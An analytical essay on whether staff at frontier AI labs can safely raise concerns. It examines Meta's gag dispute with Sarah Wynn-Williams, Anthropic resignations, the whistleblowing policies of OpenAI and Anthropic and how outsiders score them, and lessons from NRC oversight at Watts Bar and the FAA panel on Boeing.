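Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams shows what can happen when a company enforces a promise to stay silent, though it isn't about AI either. She was Facebook's global public policy director until 2017. She says the company fired her for complaining that executives had sexually harassed her. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

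When she left, she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and a requirement that disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She later took her concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Justice Department and Congress. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that covers the alleged harassment, Facebook's conduct in China and Myanmar, and harm to young users.

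Meta went to arbitration immediately. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, temporarily stopped the author from promoting her book because he found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". The book's publisher told Fortune (2025) that the order didn't mention the claims in the book. A company can win this kind of case without showing that any criticism is false, because the question is whether the author broke her promise.

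Wynn-Williams wasn't at the hearing and had no representative there. She said Meta had sent the notice to an email address she hadn't used for years, according to PPC Land.

Sources disagree about the origin of the $50,000 fine she reportedly faces for every breach. The British MP Louise Haigh described it as a penalty for breaking the order. PPC Land instead traces it to Meta's claim in the arbitration, which seeks $50,000 for each violation of the 2017 non-disparagement clause, plus other damages. There is no public evidence that an arbitrator has made her pay it, but the threat is still serious. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta says she accepted a payout of $780,000 when she agreed to arbitrate. At $50,000 each, 16 violations would cost her more than that.

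Meta's main defence is that Wynn-Williams signed voluntarily and must keep her word. This argument has some force, because Meta paid her a large sum, and a company might offer much smaller settlements if it couldn't rely on the other side's promises. Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative. She was recovering from a life-threatening condition after childbirth and needed to keep health cover for herself and two young children. Someone in that position may not be free to refuse a contract, even if she fully understands it.

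Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco on 25 June 2026, asking it to lift the order and declare the clauses unenforceable. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a press release from her lawyers, says Meta promised after 2017 to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, then forced hers into arbitration. It also alleges that Meta has photographed her at public events and wants her to disclose future appearances in advance. These are one side's accusations, and the release's claim that Meta has never denied what she reported about the company and the harassment is hard to reconcile with Meta's public statement that her harassment allegations were unfounded.

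The judge ruled against her on 4 September because she had waited too long, having taken part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for over a year before she sued (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). Meta has won an emergency order and a procedural ruling, but neither decided whether her 2017 dismissal was retaliation or whether the book is true.

An engineer at Meta might not draw such fine distinctions. She would have seen a former director, as Transformer describes, sit silently on a London stage and gesture to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook. OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity within days of the first news story, but Meta has pursued its claim for more than a year. Even if Meta is within its rights, the dispute could make staff who have signed similar agreements more cautious, particularly if they don't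 know exactly what those agreements forbid.

The effect on AI safety concerns is uncertain. Most current Meta researchers haven't signed a severance agreement, and Wynn-Williams's silence is about a book, not a report to a regulator. But a researcher who plans to warn the public after she leaves now has a good reason to refuse a payout that comes with a non-disparagement clause. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses too broad to be legal, so some of these clauses may be weaker than they look.

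### The people who resigned from Anthropic

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards AI that improves itself. He did not accuse either of retaliation. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future.

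He did lose money, because he left Anthropic after four months and none of an employee's equity vests before six. But Anthropic didn't take the equity away as a punishment. The sacrifice makes it more likely that he believed what he wrote, though it doesn't show how Anthropic treats staff who criticise it and stay.

An internal hotline could not have settled his complaint either. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report, translates much of his post, including his description of OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. This is an objection to Anthropic's whole strategy. A manager could listen patiently, disagree, and leave the researcher to accept the strategy or resign.

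His post also gives a reason for public silence besides fear of an employer. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but admit their fears in private. They may be protecting their own reputations or their company's.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That is not a very rebellious opinion at Anthropic, whose chief executive talks about similar dangers. Hubinger came closer to real criticism when he then said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

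This is good evidence that a senior person at Anthropic felt able to be blunt about its work, but weaker evidence that junior staff feel the same. Hubinger runs the research he was describing, so he was partly criticising himself, and like Nanda he would be hard to replace.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that other safety researchers had left Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026. The best known at Anthropic was Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team. In his farewell letter, he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he did not accuse anyone of punishing him. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute knew of no recent whistleblower or retaliation case at Anthropic.

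A critical resignation can come from an open workplace or from one where people are afraid to speak. A researcher may quit because she argued her case freely and lost, or because she never dared to argue it. If she then explains herself in public, she may have nothing to fear from her old employer, or she may think a public warning is worth whatever harm it brings her.

The number of such resignations doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose two labs each have 50 staff who seriously disagree with their lab's safety decisions. At the first, critics can speak freely, so only 10% resign, but 80% of those who do say why publicly. At the second, 30% resign to escape a hostile manager, but most still fear him after they leave, so only 20% of them say why publicly. Outsiders would hear four public criticisms from the first lab and three from the second, and might conclude that the first was slightly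 worse. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements in 2024, which should make its former staff more willing to say why they left.

The content of a resignation statement is more useful, because it can include claims that other people can check, such as a researcher's account that her manager stopped inviting her to meetings after she objected to a release. Coxon's complaint describes no such event, so it is evidence of how he sees the AI race but provides almost no evidence about retaliation.

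### The missing record at DeepSeek and Z.ai

The public record is nearly empty for DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of frontier models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at either company, no disputes over confidentiality agreements and no leaks of internal information.

This doesn't show that their staff can speak safely. Outsiders learn of a dispute only if someone talks, a journalist publishes the story, and they find the article. Chinese authorities restrict the press and online speech. Labour disputes in China normally go to arbitration before they reach a court, whereas Kim's accusations became public on the day he sued. The institute could also have missed reports in Chinese, as its review of whistleblowing cases cites only English-language news articles, even about a Chinese company.

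Alibaba's case shows that a Chinese technology firm can punish someone who speaks up. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Her post spread across Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media, and Alibaba fired the manager. In November it fired her too, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company. Outsiders learned of the case only because her post spread so quickly, and a technical warning about a model would probably attract far less attention.

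DeepSeek and Z.ai are also much smaller than Google or Meta, so they would probably have fewer disputes even if all four treated staff equally well. But it would be surprising if nobody at either company had ever seriously disagreed with a manager or talked to a reporter. The absence of any leaks suggests outsiders can see very little of what happens inside them.

A period without reported retaliation offers little reassurance, even at a company that journalists watch closely. The same review found no new retaliation case at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, but the disputed dismissals there came less than a year later.

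The table sets out how far each named person's claim has got.

| Case | Type of concern | Alleged harm | Standard of proof reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, xAI | Safety and bias of Grok | Dismissal | Claims in a lawsuit; no known answer or ruling |
| Gebru, Google | Risks of language models; treatment of women | Dismissal, which Google calls a resignation | Competing public accounts |
| Mitchell, Google | Google's treatment of Gebru | Dismissal | Competing public accounts |
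| Chatterjee, Google | Claims about AI chip design | Dismissal | Sworn complaint that survived a bid to dismiss it, in a tentative ruling; outcome unclear |
| Huesman, Google Cloud | A supervisor's misconduct | Blacklisting | Claims in a lawsuit |
| Wynn-Williams, Meta | Harassment and company conduct | Dismissal, then a ban on criticism | Interim order and procedural ruling for Meta; no decision on retaliation |
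| Coxon, Anthropic | The race to self-improving AI | None | No retaliation claim to test |
| Employee at Alibaba | Sexual assault | Dismissal | Press reports of the dismissal; motive disputed |

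## How much can be learned from a company's published whistleblowing policy?

If a lab has published its whistleblowing policy, outsiders can read how staff may report a concern, who handles the report and how the company promises to protect the person who made it, even before any dispute arises. They may also find gaps, such as a missing deadline or a conflict of interest. But the policy is much weaker evidence of how managers behave, because a good policy can be much harder to follow than to write.

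### Which developers publish one

Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy by 3 June 2026. OpenAI published first, releasing a three-page document five months after the scandal over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024). It replaced that document with a 13-page version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

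Anthropic followed with its own policy in December 2025. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had listed it as having no public policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits it as the first major AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This is mostly fair, but a California law passed three months earlier requires frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, so Anthropic already needed some such procedure.

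In June 2026, AIWI's campaign table still listed Anthropic's policy as unpublished. The table was probably out of date, because AIWI had announced a change to the company's rating six months earlier.

The other companies have published fragments or nothing. Google's code of conduct describes some reporting channels. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't retrieve, and Mistral says it has a policy but hasn't released it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic published policies that were also written mainly for their own staff. The number of published policies may have risen since June, as Meta told the institute it was developing a procedure for reporting AI-related risks.

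### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The table compares OpenAI's January 2026 policy with Anthropic's. The Anthropic entries combine AIWI's description of the first version with the Future of Life Institute's scores for a revision dated March 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All kinds of misconduct, plus concerns about AI safety | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
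| Who receives reports | Compliance; for misconduct, also managers, HR, Legal and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Independence | Checks for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases; Compliance's independence unclear | Both recipients hold senior posts in the company |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline that allows replies | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside provider |
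| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge a misconduct report and 30 days to give an update | None that earned marks from the institute |
| Forms of retaliation | Dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment, isolation | Full marks from the institute for listing specific examples |
| Follow-up | A possible check 30–45 days after some investigations close | No marks for monitoring |
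| Enforceability | No clearly binding language | Describes internal reports as legally protected; legal basis unclear |

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for testing and securing more powerful models. Other misconduct falls under policies it hasn't published. Because Anthropic writes the safety rules, it can change what counts as a breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has weakened a commitment to unilaterally pause development if the risks become too great. An employee who thinks the company should pause may therefore no longer have a breach to report, though they might have had one under the old rules.

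OpenAI's policy has a much broader scope, but it treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. Misconduct includes breaches of the law and intentional breaches of safety policies, and a credible report leads to an investigation. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can then pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

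Suppose the testers in the bioweapons example report their finding this way, and executives have read the test results and decided to release the model anyway. Compliance could conclude that the right people made an informed decision and close the case. That would be defensible, because a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a technical judgement. But the testers' complaint is about the executives' judgement, and the policy mentions no appeal.

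Staff can also find it hard to tell which process applies. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. A tester who notices that a colleague skipped a required evaluation often won't know whether the skip was intentional.

OpenAI's policy sets deadlines only in the part about misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern is told only that Compliance will let them know when the review is over. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also points out that California's new law requires monthly updates, which OpenAI's policy doesn't promise. The company may send them anyway.

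OpenAI's check for retaliation has a similar weakness. The company says it "may" contact people after certain investigations, such as those into retaliation, discrimination, harassment or a hostile workplace. It could also check on someone who reported a dangerous model, but it hasn't promised to.

Even 45 days is a short time. If managers review their staff every six months and a case closes at a random point between reviews, there is only about a 25% chance that the next review comes within 45 days. In the other three-quarters of cases, OpenAI would ask about retaliation before a resentful manager had written the review.

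OpenAI's definition of retaliation is fairly good. It covers a pattern of isolating someone, which could include leaving them out of meetings, something a Californian court might ignore. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some exception like this, or a single complaint would protect an underperforming employee from all criticism. However, a manager who wants to punish someone can call the punishment performance management, and Wallen Lawson's employer gave poor performance as its reason for firing him.

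The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role. AIWI had criticised the earlier policy for relying on the Legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company. AIWI considers the change a partial improvement because it still can't tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives. Security may also lead a misconduct investigation, and the investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager".

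In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A junior researcher who believed the founders were ignoring the safety policy would have had to report this to Kaplan, or to the president if the complaint was about Kaplan. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify someone who uses its hotline anonymously. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. In the 2026 version, it promises to respect anonymity but no longer includes that ban. OpenAI may have moved the rule to an internal document, or decided that the hotline's design made it unnecessary.

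Staff probably could not enforce either company's promises in court, beyond the rights they already have by law. AIWI notes that American technology companies' contracts usually let management dismiss people at will, and that OpenAI's policy contains no binding language to the contrary. Anthropic describes internal reports about its scaling policy as legally protected, but AIWI was still trying to establish which law Anthropic meant. A lawyer might still use a company's failure to follow its own policy as evidence that its stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext.

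The policy also provides some new evidence about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Since at least January, it had listed unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct, which somewhat strengthens OpenAI's claim that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni broke existing rules. But the policy doesn't name the approved apps, and managers may have tolerated Signal. It says staff are free to report concerns externally, but that doesn't clearly help the researchers, because the promise covers public authorities and METR is a nonprofit.

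### How outsiders score the policies

AIWI rates companies only on how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company states that it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, with enough detail for outsiders to judge it. At Level 2, it also publishes outcome statistics, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the number of retaliation complaints and the percentage of whistleblowers who later left.

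A company could therefore reach Level 2 even if the results it published were terrible. This is sensible, because companies would be less likely to publish bad results if doing so lowered their rating. None of the AI companies that AIWI rates has reached Level 2, but such statistics are common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published figures on whistleblowing cases. According to AIWI, Anthropic has come closest to Level 2. It has committed to monitoring how well it follows its policy, and during a review with METR it informally disclosed some information about use of the system.

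The Future of Life Institute also tries to judge quality. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, taken mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. The items are grouped into five categories, and the overall score appears to be the average of the five category scores. A panel of experts then gives each company a letter grade for governance, based on its policy, track record and legal structure. The winter scores below come from the institute's previous edition.

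| Company | Policy public by June 2026 | Policy score, winter 2025 | Policy score, summer 2026 | Governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.5 | F |
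| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |

All nine companies scored zero for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. They also scored zero for measuring how well their system works, for rules on how long to keep records, for secure documentation and for independent certification. Only Google received any marks for letting people appeal, and only Meta received any for training.

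The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero doesn't prove that a company lacks something. DeepSeek's overall zero could mean that it has no policy or that it has one nobody outside has seen. A company can also get zero for doing less than the standard requires. OpenAI may check on people after 30 to 45 days, which is better than nothing, but it gets zero for monitoring because that period is too short.

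The scores are also too rough to rank the top three companies. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous reporting that allows replies, although the policy describes such a system and OpenAI scored 10 for it in the previous edition. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI couldn't find in the policy. These apparent mistakes cancel out. Google scored 10 on all four items in the AI safety category, but its average for that category is listed as 9. If the average were 10, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, which would put it ahead of Anthropic.

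A more serious problem with Google's high score is that the company hasn't published its policy, so the institute relied on Google's own survey answers, which it acknowledges it can't verify. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two assessments used different standards and compared Google with different companies, but the contrast is a good reason to be cautious about Google's 5.6. Meta's score may likewise give some credit for plans, since the company received 8 out of 10 for AI-specific provisions while it was still developing its reporting procedure for AI risks.

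A December 2025 study of companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage dangerous capabilities, gave Microsoft 75% for speak-up culture based on even less evidence, a single sentence about reporting channels. A sentence like that would earn only Level 0 by AIWI's standard. Microsoft may still deserve a good mark, since the Future of Life Institute names it among the large companies that are unusually open about whistleblowing. But one sentence about channels can't show whether staff are willing to use them.

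### Whether practice follows the document

According to OpenAI (2026), the company introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, the month before the public learned about its exit agreements. An outsider who rated companies more highly for having a hotline would have given OpenAI credit while it was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone used the hotline to object to the agreements.

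Meta's policy score more than doubled between the two editions of the index, while the company continued to enforce its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for this contradiction. They also thought the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies.

Track records make up for some of the weaknesses of policy documents, but they raise the problem of disputed cases again. The reviewers counted OpenAI's firing of executive Ryan Beiermeister against the company. She had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The Future of Life Institute also lists Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee who said she had suffered retaliation for reporting a manager, although it notes that a judge dismissed all three of her claims. Anthropic has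 the cleanest record of the leading labs, but outsiders may not have heard about its disputes.

The strength of a published policy as evidence also depends on how many companies publish one. Suppose half of all labs treat critics well, and 90% of those labs and 70% of the others would publish a decent policy. Publication then raises the chance that a lab treats critics well only from 50% to 56%. Refusal to publish is more informative because it lowers that chance to 25%.

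Only two of nine companies publish their whistleblowing policies, so publishing is probably stronger evidence about a lab today than refusing to publish. For example, if a lab has a 50% chance of being good, and 30% of good labs and 15% of the others would publish, then publishing raises that chance to 67%, while refusing lowers it only to 45%. These percentages are invented, but refusing is weak evidence against a lab as long as most labs refuse, and it will become stronger evidence if most competitors publish.

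A policy that encourages internal reports can expose staff to harm if the company doesn't honour it. AIWI says that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported internally, and that people who had reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. These figures come from different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk for internal reporters is plausible, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally.

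### Holding a company to its words

AIWI accepts that a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. It argues that publication is still worthwhile because staff, journalists and regulators can then compare the company's conduct with its promises. Its campaign for publication began in July 2025 and has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal experts.

OpenAI's revision is the best evidence for this argument. AIWI and a group of experts reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. By AIWI's preliminary count, the 2026 version addresses eight of them at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. But outsiders could identify the remaining gaps only because they could read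 the policy.

Publication also helps an employee who is afraid to be seen asking about the procedures or taking the training. She can read a public policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, without anyone at work finding out. If her manager later leaves her out of meetings, she can point to the sentence that forbids it. That could help her persuade HR or her colleagues, though it may not help her in court.

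The drawbacks of publishing a whistleblowing policy seem small. AIWI points out that such a policy contains procedures and guarantees rather than trade secrets, and companies such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs. A company could correctly reply that publishing takes time, that hostile readers will seize on ambiguous phrases, and that implementation matters more than the document.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. He said AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the campaign began, and he declined to name it because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter, but neither its text nor a response from the company appears to be public. The company may have objected to something narrower than the call to publish, such as the way AIWI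 contacted its staff. If Koch's account is complete, the letter suggests that one company strongly disliked outside scrutiny of its reporting system, but outsiders can't use it as evidence against any particular lab.

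## How do regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft makers detect fear of speaking up?

Outsiders can learn from a published policy how staff may report a concern, but not whether staff are afraid to do so. In two older industries, outsiders have tried to find out by asking the staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for fear of speaking up at nuclear sites since the 1990s. In 2023 a panel of experts looked for it at Boeing, under a law Congress passed after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

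### The NRC's indicators

In its 2005 guidance, the NRC expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise safety concerns with their managers and the agency without fear of retaliation, but it doesn't require this by regulation. Retaliation is illegal, but a plant where employees only fear it may not be breaking any rule.

The guidance suggests several figures that a plant can track.

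| What the plant compares | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Allegations sent to the NRC, against concerns raised inside | Willingness to raise concerns internally |
| Anonymous concerns, against all concerns | Fear of retaliation |
| Retaliation complaints to the NRC, against those made inside | How well managers prevent retaliation, or the appearance of it |
| Serious problems that came to light through a failure or an outside inspector, against all concerns | Whether staff look for problems and report them |
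| Backlog and age of concerns | Whether the plant resolves what staff report |

The NRC warns that no single indicator is enough and that no fixed level marks an unhealthy workplace, so plants should watch trends. The first comparison is possible only because staff can complain to a regulator that counts the complaints.

The guidance also recommends surveys and interviews conducted by people independent of the group being questioned. Employees should be told the survey's purpose and how it will protect their identities beforehand, and should see the results afterwards. Exit interviews can reveal concerns that people were not comfortable raising while they worked there.

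Another suggestion is for senior managers to review a dismissal before it happens. They would check whether it fits earlier cases and the employee's past appraisals, and whether the supervisor seems unusually hurried. Even if the dismissal is legitimate, they would consider how to keep it from frightening colleagues. If OpenAI reviewed its dismissals of three safety researchers this way, it probably has the comparison with earlier cases that outsiders lack.

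### Watts Bar, 2016

Watts Bar is a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. In late 2015, the NRC began reviewing the plant's working environment after inspections and allegations raised concerns. On 4 January 2016, someone told a hotline run by TVA's inspector general, the utility's internal watchdog, that there was a chilled or hostile environment in the Operations department, which runs the control room. According to TVA OIG's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), the inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC.

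The NRC wrote to TVA on 23 March that a chilled work environment existed in Operations. A copy of the letter is among the papers that Kabat (2019), a lawyer for a former TVA employee, sent to federal investigators. The agency had found no serious safety violations, but operators feared retaliation, and people outside the control room had unduly influenced those inside it. Managers had not fully acted on chances to notice the problem through TVA's own reporting programmes. The NRC asked for a plan within 30 days, including an in-depth assessment by people independent of the department.

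In September, six inspectors spent four days checking whether things had improved. According to NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), they randomly selected 10–20% of employees from eight departments for focus groups. Everyone in a group came from the same department and level, so nobody had to speak in front of their boss. In total, 136 people took part in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews. Random selection avoids the main weakness of AIWI's survey of AI workers, which is that it relies on volunteers.

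Nearly everyone said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible if they did. If the 136 people had been a simple random sample and had answered separately, the margin of error on the second figure would be about eight percentage points. The actual margin is wider because people in a focus group hear one another's answers.

The inspectors then found that employees defined "nuclear safety" very narrowly, and many would not raise concerns they considered unrelated to it. These concerns included deficient procedures, work orders closed before the work was finished, and long-standing equipment faults, all of which could affect nuclear safety. A survey at an AI lab could go wrong in the same way. Staff might honestly say they would report a model that helps people make bioweapons, but still keep quiet about a skipped evaluation.

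Some employees also believed that senior managers ridiculed first-line supervisors who regularly passed concerns upwards, and gave them worse appraisals. Others said managers gave jobs to different workers or contractors who were less likely to raise problems. The inspectors recorded these perceptions and did not establish that each story was true, but people stay silent because of what they perceive.

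Most employees said they could be honest in TVA's internal surveys, but many confused the anonymous ones with others that asked for their work unit, length of service, age range and gender, so they did not believe the anonymous ones were anonymous. Those details can identify people. If a survey offers five bands for length of service, five age ranges and two genders, there are 50 possible combinations. In a unit of 20 people, each equally likely to have any combination, about two-thirds would have one that nobody else shared. Many teams at AI labs are probably smaller than that.

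Licensed operators reported slight improvements since March. Several groups doubted the improvements would last and said the next planned shutdown, in spring 2017, would be a better test because schedule pressure is greatest then. At an AI lab, the equivalent time to ask staff would be the weeks before a major release.

### The order that TVA had already broken

The second part of the inspection finished in December 2016, and NRC (2017) reported an apparent violation of an order that TVA had accepted in 2009 after earlier problems of the same kind. The order required TVA to review dismissals and other penalties before imposing them, to check that they were not retaliatory and to limit any chilling effect. From November 2014 to August 2016, managers at Watts Bar did not complete the required review form for multiple penalties.

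TVA agreed to new terms through mediation, and the NRC made them binding in July 2017. NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2017) sets out the main ones:

- A board chaired by a vice president or someone more senior reviews proposed suspensions, dismissals and forced redundancies.
- Independent auditors check that process eight times over three years.
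- Outside assessors examine the safety culture at all three of TVA's nuclear plants and its corporate nuclear office, then repeat the exercise about two years later.
- TVA judges its nuclear vice presidents and plant managers partly on whether staff can raise concerns.

The NRC scheduled a public meeting near the plant in October 2018 to hear about progress, according to Occupational Health and Safety's *NRC Holding Public Meeting on Status of TVA's Work Environment* (2018). In August 2020, the NRC was still inspecting work environment issues at TVA's corporate office and all three plants.

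The NRC did well to find the fear before it had found any serious safety violation. But it missed that managers had neglected the 2009 order for nearly two years, even though it had its own inspectors at the plant. Lochbaum (2017), in *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu*, acknowledges that TVA did write the procedure the order required, so an inspector who checked only for a written procedure would not have noticed the neglect.

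*Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, a critical commentary from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the inspector general's report on how chilled environments, in which workers fear speaking up, recurred at TVA over a decade. None of the 51 actions that TVA planned in response to the 2016 letter concerned its upper management, and the inspector general suggested that this might help explain the recurrence.

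Fear of speaking up varied across TVA. Operators at Sequoyah, another TVA plant, told TVA OIG interviewers that they generally felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A company-wide average could have hidden the problem at Watts Bar, just as the average from a lab-wide survey could hide fear within a single team.

### Why the fine against TVA failed

The NRC had much more trouble proving individual acts of retaliation. In August 2020, it announced a fine of $606,942 against TVA for punishing two former workers who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment (NRC, 2020). It also banned a former vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years.

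A licensing board, the NRC's internal tribunal, then ruled against the agency's staff over the ban. Conner and Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert* explains that the staff had described several examples of protected activity but had not connected them to the executive's decision to dismiss one of the two workers. The staff argued that they only had to show that a person of reasonable caution would believe he dismissed her partly because of that activity. The majority held that the issue was what he actually knew, and one judge dissented.

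The staff later withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct for three of the four violations but kept the fine. In November 2021, a licensing board unanimously dismissed three violations and part of the fourth, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021). The NRC later withdrew its action against TVA, according to the title of its letter, *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*.

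In 2016, the NRC concluded that operators at Watts Bar feared retaliation, without proving why any manager had punished anyone. An agency can measure fear by asking enough employees, but it needs evidence of a particular manager's reasons to prove retaliation.

### The expert panel at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates some of that work to Boeing. More than 1,000 people in a Boeing unit do tasks such as approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting parts. They must act independently of the company even though it pays their salaries. Safety testers at an AI lab are in a similar position, because they too may have to delay a product their employer wants to release.

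The panel's 24 members came from organisations including NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers. It began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys run by the company and two unions. They also interviewed Boeing and FAA employees in more than 250 sessions, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

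Boeing employees had several ways to report a safety concern but did not understand which to use or when. The company launched an online portal called Speak Up in 2019 and described it as a preferred channel. Employees did not trust that it was anonymous and would rather tell their manager. Those who filed a report did not always learn the outcome.

Boeing staff took most of their concerns to a manager instead of filing a Speak Up report. Telling a manager can work well, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or resolved them systematically. Anyone who judged Boeing by the number of Speak Up reports would have missed most of its staff's concerns.

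The panel traced some of the fear to how Boeing divided authority. A manager who decided an employee's pay, promotion and discipline could also have to investigate a safety report from within the same reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit that works for the FAA, but managers could still punish someone through their salary or their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Some members of the unit said that their leaders treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

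The report says that "some" employees feared retaliation but gives no percentage, so nobody can compare Boeing with Watts Bar or check later whether the fear has declined. The interviews may have understated the fear. Boeing arranged their logistics, and some interviewees mentioned a briefing from its legal department beforehand, which may have been routine but which a nervous employee could have taken as a warning. The surveys could overstate the fear, because two unions with members on the panel had run some of them, and unions have their own disagreements with management.

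Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Panel members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which kept the company's proprietary information out of the report. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's protections for the FAA's delegates were working, the company provided none.

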